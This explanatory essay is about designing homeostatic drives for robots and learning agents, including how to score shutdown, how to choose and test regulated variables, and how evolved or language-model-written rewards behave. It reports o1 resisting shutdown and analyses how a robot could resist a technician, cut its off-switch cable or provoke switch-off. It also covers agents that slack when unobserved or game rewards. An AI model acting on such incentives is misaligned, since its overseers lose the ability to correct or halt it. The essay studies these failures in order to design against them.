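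The cause is harder to establish, because three explanations all predict some resistance. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* attributes similar behaviour in o1, an earlier OpenAI model, to the kind of basic drive that theorists had long predicted. That may be right, since a model trained to finish tasks has a reason to keep going until it has finished. The model may also be imitating the many stories in its training data about machines that resist being switched off, or it may misjudge which of two conflicting instructions takes priority.

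These tests also cannot show whether an integrity variable would make a model more likely to avoid being switched off. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the variable and one without, and give both the same shutdown tests.

### Designing for shutdown

The simplest option is to leave shutdown out of the drive. The designer ensures that pressing the switch does not change any reading, so the robot never records shutdown as starvation or injury. This removes the direct penalty, but the robot that is 50 units short of charge can still gain 30 points by staying on.

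A designer can remove that incentive too by scoring shutdown as neutral. When someone presses the switch, the program gives the robot the score it would have expected from continuing: 30 points for the hungry robot, −20 for the full one, and −10 for the one that loses 1 point per step. Many reinforcement learning programs do something similar when a training run reaches its time limit. They replace the missing rewards with the agent's estimate of the value of its last state, so the agent doesn't learn to treat the interruption as good or bad.

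The estimate has to be accurate. If the program credits the robot with 30 points when continuing is worth only 25, the robot gains 5 by provoking its owner into switching it off. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* offers the alternative of learning the score from an expert's runs, including how they end. It warns that if too much of the reward comes from the ending, the agent may stop distinguishing good runs from others that finish the same way. And a robot that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to keep the switch working. If the shortest route to the charger runs over the switch's cable, the robot loses no reward by cutting it.

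The designer can also take integrity out of the reward and make it a limit on what the robot does. The robot might refuse to walk on a cracked leg or charge a battery above 60 °C, but earn no reward for being undamaged. A limit such as "Keep damage below 50 units" could require the robot to fend off a technician who has come to take it apart. But "Take no action that would raise damage above 50 units" applies only to the robot's own actions, so it wouldn't require the robot to stop the technician.

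Such a limit still leaves the robot with the reason to stay on that Omohundro described, which comes from its task. Even a dishwashing robot that places no value on its own survival can lose reward if someone switches it off halfway through the dishes, so its designer would need to score shutdown as neutral for the dishwashing task as well as for the battery level.

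## How can a designer choose a set of variables and test it?

After deciding how to score shutdown, a designer still has to choose which variables the agent should regulate. Several researchers have published criteria, but mostly to describe animals or to define a type of agent, not to help someone build a robot. The criteria conflict even on familiar quantities such as heart rate.

### Published criteria

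Ashby's criterion is survival, so he counts a rat's pulse as an essential variable, but physiologists would not count it as a regulated one. In *A physiologist's view of homeostasis*, Modell, Cliff and colleagues (2015) separate the variables that a body regulates from those it changes to do so. The body regulates blood pressure, for example. Sensors in the arteries measure it, and the nervous system speeds up or slows the heart to keep it within a range. No sensor in that system measures heart rate directly. Heart rate is an *adjusted variable*, one that changes to keep another steady.

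Modell and colleagues count a variable as regulated only if it has all five parts of a feedback loop, from the sensor to the effectors. Creatinine, a waste product, fails this test because the body has no sensor for it, even though its level in the blood stays fairly constant.

Some variables can play both roles. The body normally regulates carbon dioxide, but if the blood becomes too acidic or too alkaline, the body lets carbon dioxide move well outside its normal range to correct the acidity. Similarly, a robot might normally keep its arm motors cool but let them heat up while steadying someone who has stumbled.

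A designer can make regulation worse by confusing the variables an agent should keep stable with the variables it should change to keep them stable. Suppose a designer gives the speed of a robot's cooling fan a setpoint of 1,000 revolutions per minute. The robot then loses reward for speeding up the fan when its motors are hot.

Lee and colleagues list three properties (separateness from the outside world, stability and being the source of reward), but these are less helpful for choosing variables. They acknowledge that stability requires active regulation, so a designer can't check for it before building the agent. Any variable becomes a source of reward once the designer rewards the agent for regulating it. Only separateness helps narrow the choice, as it would exclude room temperature, for example.

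Diego Candia-Rivera's *Interoceptive machine framework* sets four requirements that researchers can measure:

- The agent keeps explicit estimates of its own condition, such as its energy or internal load.
- Those variables stay within bounds when something disturbs them.
- The agent tracks its own uncertainty, and this changes how it learns, explores or decides.
- The agent changes its subgoals when its internal state drifts.

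These requirements apply to a whole agent, and Candia-Rivera does not intend them as a way to choose variables. They do exclude what the framework calls "passive telemetry", readings that the agent records but does not act on. They would exclude, for example, a motor thermometer that only sends data to the manufacturer.

The table applies each approach to four candidates for a robot.

| Candidate | Needed for survival (Ashby) | Separate, stable, source of reward (Lee) | Tracks own condition and guides behaviour (Candia-Rivera) | Sensed and held in range (Modell) |
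|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Fan speed | Accept if the robot overheats without the fan | Reject, because it has to vary | Reject, because it has to vary | Reject |
| Bearing wear, with no sensor | Accept | Reject, because it can't affect the reward | Accept if the robot can estimate it | Reject |
| Number of faces seen | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept on the five parts alone |

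Ashby's criterion is the best starting point because it identifies what could break the robot. The physiologists' distinction then rules out fan speed. The designer should be more careful about applying it to bearing wear, because the physiologists are describing what a body does regulate, not what it should regulate. If an important quantity has no sensor, the designer should consider adding one.

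These approaches only cover the agent's own condition, so the designer has to consider harm to other people separately. For example, none of them would add a variable for the food that thaws in someone's freezer when a robot trips the circuit breaker.

### Units and weights

Adding a variable changes the reward for correcting all the others. With the Euclidean drive, a temperature error of 40 units cuts the reward for a 30-unit charge from 30 to 10. A third variable that is 120 units off cuts it further, to 3.5.

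The choice of units matters too. If the temperature error of 40 is in degrees Celsius, the same error is 72 in degrees Fahrenheit:

| Unit | Drive at the start | Reward for charging | Reward for cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | √(30² + 40²) = 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Fahrenheit | √(30² + 72²) = 78 | 6 | 48 |

Cooling was worth twice as much as charging and is now worth eight times as much, although the robot's condition is the same.

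A designer can divide each error by the distance from the setpoint to the edge of the viability zone, so that an error of 1 always means the robot has reached a limit. Errors above and below the setpoint may need different scales, since a battery 10 degrees above its setpoint may be in more danger than one 10 degrees below.

The designer can also leave out the square root and define the drive as the sum of the squared errors. Eliminating a 30-unit charge error then earns a reward of 900 whatever the temperature is. This is safer when a variable might get stuck, as damage does when a robot can't repair itself.

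Weights are still necessary, but they don't guarantee that the robot will put its own condition first. The *Interoceptive machine framework* subtracts a weighted penalty for internal deviations from the task reward, and suggests that this may keep task success from compensating for severe internal instability. But if overheating subtracts 50 points and finishing a job adds 60, the robot will finish the job even if doing so makes it overheat. Only a hard limit, or a penalty larger than any possible task reward, prevents this.

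### One learner or several?

A designer can also give each drive its own learner. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a simulated grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. The agent had one internal level per resource. Each level started at 0.5, had a setpoint of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent had 30,000 steps to learn.

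One version used a single DQN, rewarded for reducing the combined drive. The other used four smaller DQNs, each rewarded for reducing only its own drive. It added the four DQNs' value estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total. For example, with only two DQNs, if the food DQN's estimates are 5 for left and 1 for right, and the water DQN's are 0 and 3, the agent goes left because the totals are 5 and 4. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total.

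The single learner needed a long period of mostly random moves at the start to do well. The four learners did as well as the best single learners, or better, with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one drive provides exploration for the others. While the food learner is directing the agent to food, the water learner also gets data from places that its own policy would not have led to.

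Halfway through, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The four learners kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

The drive formula may explain part of this difference. The single learner's drive was the square root of the sum of the errors raised to the fourth power. With one level stuck 15 units too high, the drive is about 225, and correcting a one-unit error in another level lowers it by only 0.002. A separate learner earns a reward of 1 for the same correction. A single learner whose drive was the sum of the squared errors would also have earned 1, but the experiment did not include one.

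*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), from the same group, extended this work. Across a variety of simulated environments, agents with separate learners coped better with change and continued to maintain homeostasis well as the number of needs grew. This is encouraging for designers with long lists of variables, because a single learner has to deal with every combination of their levels. With ten levels per variable, four variables have 10,000 possible combinations and eight have 100 million.

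*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also favours keeping objectives separate, though it accepts that several drives don't by themselves rule out a single reward. Separate learners still share one body, so conflicts between them have to be settled. Adding up their value estimates is a crude way to do this, because each learner estimates an action's value as if it alone would choose every later action. Dulberg and colleagues suggest training another learner to adjust the weights of the drives as conditions change.

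### Which needs should the agent monitor most closely?

An agent with limited sensing may be unable to monitor every variable well. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that had to find food and water on a six-by-six grid. Its hunger and thirst channels each started at a maximum of 5 and fell by one level per step, and the agent died if either reached 0. A third channel, suffocation, got worse while the agent stood on water but could not kill it. A fourth channel never changed and served as a control.

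The agent shared a fixed amount of sensory accuracy among the four channels. If it shared this equally, each reading was correct 65 per cent of the time. Otherwise it could read one channel correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other three about 57 per cent of the time. The researchers counted how often agents survived for 60 steps, using 11 layouts and 32 runs of 100 trials per layout:

| How the agent shared its accuracy | Survival |
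|---|---|
| Equally | 19.9 per cent |
| More for the most urgent need | 41.4 per cent |
| More for the least urgent need | Between about 11 and 18 per cent |

Concentrating on one channel helped only if it was the right one. An agent that always concentrated on hunger did as well as one that switched on easy layouts where hunger was the main problem. When the more urgent need alternated between hunger and thirst, switching between them raised survival by 23.5 percentage points.

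The equal-sharing agent used a quarter of its accuracy on a channel that never changed and so gave it no information. Without that channel, it could have read the other three correctly 87 per cent of the time. But this might not have helped. When Grimbly and colleagues gave the agents more total accuracy, survival fell, apparently because the equal-sharing agents committed too firmly to their plans.

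This trade-off applies when variables share a sensor or limited processing time, as when one camera must both inspect an arm for cracks and watch the person nearby. Many robots don't face it, because reading a battery gauge doesn't make a thermometer less accurate.

### Priorities that adapt

The right priorities can also depend on where a robot operates. A robot with a charger in every room can let its battery run lower than one whose only charger is in the garage. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) proposes a framework that keeps a robot's drives on comparable scales and lets their priorities change during its lifetime. The resulting rewards work with existing methods for balancing several objectives.

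*Adaptive motivation in a biomimetic action selection mechanism* tested a similar idea in a simple survival task. The robot adjusted its motivation to how plentiful resources were, which let it behave more economically when conditions allowed, without reducing its chances of survival. Its earlier experience also strongly affected its choice between a common resource and a scarce one. A robot that has adapted to one home may therefore start with the wrong priorities in the next.

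Adaptation also makes testing harder. Romero and colleagues' Baxter robot ignored people when its task had a higher priority, so a designer would want to be sure that a robot can't learn that ranking after it leaves the laboratory. One precaution is to fix the priority of anything that protects people while letting the robot adapt the priority of charging.

### Disturb a variable and watch the response

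The psychologist William Powers theorized that animals act to control what they perceive. According to The Psychologist, researchers can test whether an individual controls a particular perception by disturbing that perception in various ways and checking whether the individual's actions oppose the disturbances. Powers's term "controlled variable" means a regulated variable, whereas Modell and colleagues use the same term for an adjusted one.

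To apply the test to a robot, a tester needs to know what the disturbance would do if the robot didn't respond. Suppose a heater would warm an idle robot's motors by 10 °C. If a working robot's motors warm by only 1 °C because it slows down and moves somewhere cooler, the robot is regulating motor temperature or something closely tied to it. If the motors warm by the full 10 °C, the robot either isn't regulating their temperature or has no way to cool them.

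To find out which of two related quantities the robot regulates, the tester has to disturb one without disturbing the other. For example, heating only the thermometer raises the reading but not the motor's temperature. If the robot stops to cool down, it is responding to the reading, as it should, but it would also keep running with a hot motor if the thermometer stayed cool.

Testers should check how the agent responds when each variable is too low and when it is too high. A robot might go to the charger when its battery is drained but do nothing when the battery is overcharged, because the designer set only a lower limit. Testers should also repeat the test when another need is urgent. For example, a robot that avoids bumping into people when its battery is full may push past them when the battery is nearly empty.

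This shows what the robot regulates, but not whether it should. Kismet would pass easily for the number of faces in view.

### Remove a variable and compare

To find out whether a variable is worth including, a designer can train one set of agents with it and another without it. The designer needs to compare the two sets on outcomes that are measured the same way for both, such as burnt-out motors, hours worked or user complaints. The drive can't be used for this comparison because removing a variable changes how it is calculated.

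A useful third comparison is to add a dummy variable, a number that never changes. If this affects behaviour as much as adding temperature does, the effect probably comes from making the agent's problem larger rather than from temperature.

Testers should compare agents in more than one setting. The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* were also trained to predict their own position. When the researchers removed this objective, performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones, so testing only in small arenas would have made the objective look useless.

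Dulberg and colleagues fixed a reading in an agent that had already learned, which is a separate test of what happens to the other variables when a sensor fails. A charge gauge is likely enough to stick at 100 per cent that the fault is worth simulating before a robot is sold.

### Break the usual correlations

An agent may do well only because two quantities normally change together, as oxygen and carbon dioxide do in human breathing. Testers can look for such cases by listing what each sensor actually measures and building situations in which that measurement is misleading.

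Grimbly and colleagues tested agents in an environment where food sometimes turned to poison when an agent stepped onto it. At the lowest rate of poisoning they tested, 56 per cent of the agents that concentrated their accuracy on their most urgent need survived, compared with 22 per cent of those that divided it equally among their needs. When the chance of poisoning was 10 per cent, survival fell to 8 and 4 per cent respectively. Concentrating on the most urgent need still helped, but it offered little protection once what the agents had learned about food became less reliable.

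### Look at what the trained agent tracks

Two agents can earn similar rewards in very different ways. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* uses methods from the study of animals to examine how its agents behave. The agents live in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. They see only the nearest 9 by 11 squares.

The researchers' reward depends on health, food, drink and energy. At each step, the program starts with 0.1, adds 0.1 for each variable above half its maximum and subtracts 0.1 for each one below. They write that the reward is positive only when all four are above half, but their formula gives 0.5 in that case, 0.3 with one variable below half and 0.1 with two below. The size of a shortage doesn't affect the reward, so an agent could neglect one need completely and still collect 60 per cent of the maximum for as long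 as it survived. Calculating the reward for a few cases by hand would catch this kind of mistake before training.

Early in training, the agents mostly stayed near their starting point. After about 20,000 training updates, they abruptly began to travel further and to trade off food and water more strategically. To find out how the agents chose where to eat, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the agents' decisions. The agents preferred places they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. Being near water made no clear difference to their choice.

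The researchers could also use the activity of an agent's neural network to predict its position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. This worked only for agents with the extra objective of predicting their own position.

The same methods could reveal whether a robot tracks something its designer left out, or uses an unwanted shortcut. For example, if a home robot's decisions to recharge depend less on its battery than on whether anyone is in the room, it may have learned to stop working when nobody is watching. But finding a quantity in the network doesn't prove that the robot uses it, so the tester should also change that quantity and check whether the robot's behaviour changes.

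### Choosing variables for a home-help robot

Consider a wheeled robot with one arm that washes dishes and fetches things for an older person who lives alone. It has a battery, a cooling fan, cameras, and sensors for temperature and force. Its designer might treat nine candidate variables as follows:

| Candidate | Decision | Reason | Test that would expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | Regulate, with a setpoint of 80 per cent | The robot stops without it | Fit an old battery with half the capacity and see whether the robot gets stranded |
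| Motor temperature | Regulate, with a hard upper limit | Heat damages the motors | Warm a motor without warming its thermometer |
| Fan speed | Reject | It has to vary to keep the motors cool | Partly block the vent and check that the fan speeds up |
| Joint wear | Report it, but don't include it in the drive | The robot can't repair itself, and might otherwise resist a technician | Fit a worn joint, then send someone to remove it |
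| Force on people | Set a hard limit | Hurting someone doesn't affect the robot's own condition | Put a padded dummy between the robot and its charger when its battery is low |
| Faces in view | Reject | A photograph could satisfy it, and the resident may want to be alone | In a trial version that includes it, count interruptions while the resident reads |
| Dishes washed | Reject | Washing clean plates would increase it | In a trial version that includes it, leave the robot with only clean plates |
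| Dirty dishes waiting | Regulate, with a setpoint of zero | This is the work the resident wants done | Leave an empty cupboard open and see whether the robot hides dishes in it |
| Uncertainty about its position | Use it to slow the robot down, but don't include it in the drive | The robot could keep it low by never leaving the charger | Rearrange the furniture and check that the robot slows down but keeps working |

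The drive now contains charge, temperature and one task variable, dirty dishes.

To put the variables on the same scale, the designer could count 20 dirty dishes as an error of 1. If the robot needs 20 per cent charge to get back to its charger safely, charge has an error of 1 at that level, which is 60 percentage points below its setpoint. The drive could then be a weighted sum of the squared errors, with a weight of 1 for charge and 0.5 for dishes. This example assumes that the motors are cool.

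With 10 dirty dishes, washing 5 lowers the dish error from 0.5 to 0.25, which reduces the drive by 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.0625) = 0.094. If the work uses 6 percentage points of charge, the charge error rises by 0.1. For a robot that starts with an error of $x$, this adds

$$(x + 0.1)^2 - x^2 = 0.2x + 0.01$$

to the drive. The two effects balance when $x$ is about 0.42, which is a charge of about 55 per cent. A robot that looks only one batch ahead will wash the dishes above that level and recharge below it.

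If the designer doubles the weight on dishes to 1, the balance point falls to about 27 per cent. A robot that starts a batch at that level finishes it with about 21 per cent, barely enough to get back. A few extra pans could leave it stranded, so the designer should test the robot with several weights and with jobs that take longer than expected.

Two needs can also conflict. Three regulated variables make three pairs, and a tester can easily set up a conflict for each, for example by giving a robot with hot motors a full sink. Ten variables would make 45 pairs, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

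All these tests look for problems that someone has already thought of. To find others, the designer could record ordinary facts about the household for a few weeks before the robot arrives and again afterwards, with the resident's permission. These might include electricity use, noise at night and how much the resident walks. If the robot fetches everything and the resident stops walking to the kitchen, the robot's drive will stay low, but the records will show the change.

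## Could evolution or learning choose the variables instead?

The designer of the home-help robot had to accept or reject nine candidate variables. In animals, natural selection determined which variables are regulated, without a designer. Researchers have therefore tried using simulated evolution, or another automatic search, to decide what an agent should regulate. Most hope to find better variables than a person would choose. Some theorists also have a philosophical motive, because they doubt that a need can belong to an agent if a designer put it there.

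### Whose needs are they?

The doubt comes from enactive theorists, who hold that cognition arises from an organism's efforts to sustain itself. *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) defines an autonomous system as several processes that together produce and maintain an identity "under precarious conditions".

A living cell fits this definition. Its metabolism builds its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the metabolism needs. Because each process depends on the others, the cell separates itself from its surroundings, and nobody outside has to decide what belongs to it. The cell is precarious because each process would run down without the rest.

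A robot's parts don't depend on each other in this way. A robot with a flat battery can sit unused for a month and work again after a recharge, but nobody can revive a starved rat by feeding it. Because the robot also can't rebuild itself, its goals belong to its designer, and Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that it "can only follow the laws contained in its design", however adaptive it looks.

Adding a drive doesn't answer this objection. Di Paolo and Iizuka reject the idea that cognition is satisfying internal demands as firmly as the idea that it is responding to stimuli, because both give the agent "a role of obedience". They think artificial autonomy is possible, but the designer would have to create the conditions for an identity to form and maintain itself, perhaps in the agent's patterns of behaviour rather than its chemistry. They say their own models come nowhere near this.

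A functionalist would reply that a need is whatever plays the right causal role. If falling charge makes a robot look for a socket, and a full battery makes it stop, then charge plays the role of hunger no matter who wrote the rule. Animals didn't choose to be hungry either. Reinforcement learning fits this view well because, as Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, the learning process works the same way wherever the reward signal comes from.

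An enactive theorist can answer that hunger belongs to the rat because it helps maintain the body that produces it, no matter who chose it. I think the two sides are therefore answering different questions, one about who chose the hunger and the other about what it does for the body.

The functionalist reply is enough for a designer who only wants the robot to stay charged, since the enactive argument gives no reason to expect that a built-in drive would control charge badly. But the reply doesn't show that the robot has purposes of its own, which matters to anyone asking whether a robot has interests.

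### Searching for a reward

A designer may know what a successful lifetime looks like without knowing which reward would produce one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the two. Their *fitness function* is the designer's score for everything an agent does in its lifetime. The *reward function* is what the agent learns from at each step. The search tries many reward functions, lets agents learn with each one in a range of environments, and keeps the one with the highest average fitness:

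$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $h$ is the history of an agent that learned from reward $r$ in a randomly drawn environment, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. One candidate is to reward the agent directly for fitness, so the best reward must do at least as well as that. The experiments tested whether the best reward does better.

In one experiment, food and water were in two corners of a six-by-six grid. An agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for one step. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned about ten steps after a drink on average. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This was the best one:

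| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 points per step when it is also thirsty, although the fitness function doesn't include thirst. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because agents with too large a penalty drank plenty but didn't eat enough. The search found a variable that a designer who listed only hunger would have omitted.

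Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later ran a foraging experiment in which the agent needed something less obvious than water. Its world was a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only when they were on the same square, and it planned as if its current observation contained all the relevant information.

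The candidate rewards combined two terms:

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

The first term, $\phi_F$, is 1 just after a meal and 0 when the agent is hungry. In the second, $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation, so the term rewards it for doing things it hasn't done lately. The agent has to keep that record itself, so both terms depend on its internal state. Average results over 200 sampled environments, with lifetimes of 10,000 steps, were:

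| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on not repeating itself | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent that earned reward only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model of the world predicted food where it had eaten before, so the agent got stuck. With the best reward function, the agent earned 0.89 for an action it hadn't taken for ten steps, about six times as much as for a meal, and it searched one corridor after another.

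The best reward differs from fitness because one agent has a short life and another can't see the worm or remember where it has looked. Given unlimited time, full information and a suitable learning algorithm, an agent rewarded only for fitness would eventually do as well as possible. The agents' limits are also why reward shaping would not have been enough. Ng, Harada and Russell's bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the forager's best policy under the fitness reward was the one that got stuck.

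In a third experiment, food came in boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function led the agent to open them anyway, so it was ready when food appeared.

None of these searches invented a variable. Singh and colleagues included the term for not repeating actions because they suspected that systematic exploration would help, and the search found its weight. That term isn't a satiable drive, because there is always something the agent hasn't done lately. Searching for good fitness doesn't guarantee the restraint that makes satiable drives attractive.

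The method also requires a lot of testing. The box experiment had 54,000 candidate reward functions. Testing each for 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps takes 108 billion steps, or more than 3,000 years for a robot that takes one step per second. A designer would have to search in simulation or find a far more efficient way to search.

### Simulated births and deaths

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated agents living among plants and predators without assigning them a fitness score. Agents with enough energy reproduced, while others starved or were eaten. Each agent inherited two neural networks. One evaluated the agent's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned to repeat those that improved the first network's evaluation. This resembles drive reduction, with an inherited network in place of the drive formula. Learning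 and evolution together produced more successful populations than either did alone.

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, use a similar arrangement with a modern learning algorithm, PPO. Each agent inherits weights that turn food, movement and sensor readings into a reward, and it learns how to earn that reward. Eating adds energy and moving uses it up. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero, and it can also die at random, with a probability that depends on its age and energy.

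Suppose one prey animal inherits a weight of −2 for sensing a predator nearby, and another inherits a weight of zero. The first can learn to keep its distance before anything bites it. If it leaves more offspring as a result, the negative weight spreads, and the population evolves something like fear even though no one listed fear as a variable.

### A robot evolved around its metabolism

These agents' energy is a number in a program. *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* (Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues, 2010) came closer to modeling a physical body by giving a simulated robot microbial fuel cells, which EcoBot-II had used to generate electricity from insects. *Microbial fuel cell driven behavioral dynamics in robot simulations* (Montebelli, Lowe and colleagues) had shown how to simulate the cells realistically without much computing.

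Lowe and colleagues evolved a controller that combined what the robot saw with the state of its artificial metabolism, and tested it on a standard problem with two resources. Two workable strategies evolved. In both, regular cycles in the robot's activity acted like motivations, though nobody had programmed in a drive.

The researchers then changed the robot's metabolism but kept the evolved controller. The robot adapted less well, and its ability to anticipate declined even when the new metabolic constraints were much lighter.

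Lowe and colleagues take this as support for the view that an autonomous robot's motivation should be grounded in its energy supply. The result shows that the controller had come to depend on the details of this metabolism. But an automatic pilot tuned for one aircraft may also fly another badly, even if the second is easier to fly, and that would not be evidence that the pilot had needs. A controller evolved with many different metabolisms would be a useful comparison, because it might cope with the change. The result also gives designers a reason to repeat their tests after fitting a better battery.

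### Language models that write rewards

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind handed the writing of rewards to language models. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, keep a population of pairs, each made up of a reward program and a policy trained to maximise it. A generation has five stages:

1. Every new reward program gets a new policy, trained from scratch with a fixed amount of practice.
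2. The system scores every policy on every reward, including those it never trained on.
3. It measures how well the policies do on their own rewards and how much they differ from each other.
4. A pair survives only if no other policy does better on its reward, and if its policy beats random behaviour.
5. One language model, the Planner, looks at these results, picks parents and describes what new behaviour to try. Another, the Mutator, writes the reward programs.

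Bolouri and colleagues ran this three times in each of four simulated environments: a card table with no set game, a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called Cheetah. They compared it with two simpler versions. One passed surviving rewards straight to the Mutator, and the other generated each reward independently.

| Final population, averaged over environments | Habitats | No Planner | Independent rewards |
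|---|---|---|---|
| Skill on own reward (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Diversity of behaviour | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The Cheetah learned to gallop backwards, crawl and jump on the spot. On the card table, the rewards progressed from putting cards in ascending order to playing games that involved prime numbers and divisibility.

The diversity scores are hard to compare because each method measures its policies against its own rewards. In a fairer test on ten new card tasks, Bolouri and colleagues froze 15 policies from each method and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 episodes, the controller with the Habitats policies had a win rate of 62 per cent against policies trained on the specific task for 20,000 episodes, compared with 53 and 47 per cent for the other two methods. The comparison leaves out the computation used to evolve the policies, which is reasonable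 only if they are reused many times.

The survival rule favours rewards that an agent can learn quickly and that call for behaviour no other policy already provides. A reward's survival doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is useful or keeps anything in working order. Suppose a kitchen robot has one reward for carrying a full glass without spilling and another for spinning on the spot. If the robot can't learn to carry the glass within its allotted practice, that reward dies out, while the one for spinning survives. A reward can also disappear because a more general policy does better on it. On the card table, a policy trained on a reward called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* displaced several specialists at once, and the Planner then had to rebuild the variety.

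The reward programs in Habitats can keep a running record during an episode, so the Mutator could in principle write a hunger counter. The present rule would keep that counter if it led to a distinctive skill, whether or not the agent needed food. Habitats wasn't designed to find homeostatic variables, and its four environments include no battery to charge or damage to avoid.

### The choice moves elsewhere

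Each of these methods takes some decisions away from the designer and leaves others in place.

| Method | What the search settled | What people still chose |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | How much to reward eating, avoiding thirst or trying something new | The fitness score, the candidate terms and the worlds |
| Ackley and Littman | How agents judge their situation | What agents sense, what kills them and when they reproduce |
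| Kanagawa and Doya | The weights in the reward | The inputs to the reward, the cost of moving and the risk of death |
| Lowe and colleagues | How the controller responds to its metabolism | The fuel cells, the two resources and the measure of success |
| Habitats | The reward programs | The survival rule, the data that rewards can use and the environments |

A designer could try to automate the last column as well, for example by searching for a good fitness function. But that search would need a criterion for judging fitness functions, and someone would have to supply it. The regress ends either with a person's choice or, as for animals, with a world that nobody designed. In a simulated world it ends with a person's choice, even if the program contains no line labelled "fitness", because someone decided how much energy a plant provides and how much a step uses.

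Evolved needs therefore don't satisfy the enactive critics. Di Paolo and Iizuka think evolutionary robotics is still far from achieving real autonomy, though they see it as perhaps the surest route because the designer constrains the result less and less directly.

Moving the choice can still be worthwhile for an engineer, because it is often easier to judge a year of results than to list the variables that will produce them. Suppose an owner gives a dishwashing robot one point per clean dish and subtracts 2,000 for each burnt-out motor. A robot that regulates charge and dirty dishes washes 9,000 dishes and burns out two motors, so it scores 5,000. A robot that also regulates motor temperature washes 8,000 and burns out none, so it scores 8,000. The search would choose the second robot even though nobody had decided that temperature matters. The search can also use information that arrives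 far too late to serve as a reward, such as a repair bill at the end of the year.

Selection also fails to penalize any harm that the fitness score leaves out. A third robot might wash 8,500 dishes but draw so much current that it trips the circuit breaker every week, cutting power to the freezer and spoiling the food. It would still beat the other two, because the score doesn't count spoiled food.

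Changing the fitness function can change how an evolved robot does a task as well as which task it does. McHale and Husbands evolved a simulated robot to seek and collect balls, and added energy constraints to the fitness function to influence how it did so. They call the choice of fitness function a key determinant of the behaviour that evolves.

### Knowing what the agent regulates

A homeostatic agent with four variables needs at least twelve numbers set by hand. A search could instead tune all of them to the environment where the agent will work, but the designer then has to work out what the numbers mean.

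Even the small table from the hunger and thirst experiment is easy to misread. It gives a fed agent 1.0 when it is thirsty and only 0.5 when it isn't, but this doesn't show that thirst makes a meal better. An agent can be fed and thirsty only if thirst returns just after it eats, which is so rare that Singh and colleagues left such cases out of their analysis. The 1.0 therefore had little effect on the search's result, though it could matter in an environment where the combination was common.

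Repeating a search can also produce different answers. *The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots* (2026) compares hand-set and evolved priorities in small wheeled robots. The designers had given hunger a weight of 0.6 in the decision to explore. Three evolutionary runs changed it to 0.48, −0.19 and 0.13, so in one run hunger slightly discouraged exploration. All three weakened the reflex to avoid obstacles, from 0.9 to between 0.53 and 0.79. A designer who saw only one run couldn't tell which changes suited the environment and which were accidents.

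*Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that evolution starts with agents that learn from reward, and that helpful mutations gradually add other information to the learning process. Later generations learn faster and rely less on explicit reward. If robots evolved this way, their list of rewarded variables could stay the same while other signals came to shape most of what they learned.

The rewards in Habitats are short programs that a person can read, which is an advantage over the judging network that Ackley and Littman's agents inherited. But reading a reward doesn't reveal everything a policy will do to earn it. Bolouri and colleagues warn that outside a controlled simulation, automatically generated objectives could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in the evaluation or weaken human oversight. They call for any real-world use to have restricted permissions, independent evaluation,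 human approval before deployment and a reliable way to halt the system. The survival rule doesn't check for any of these safeguards, so a reward that gave an agent a reason to avoid being halted could survive as easily as any other.
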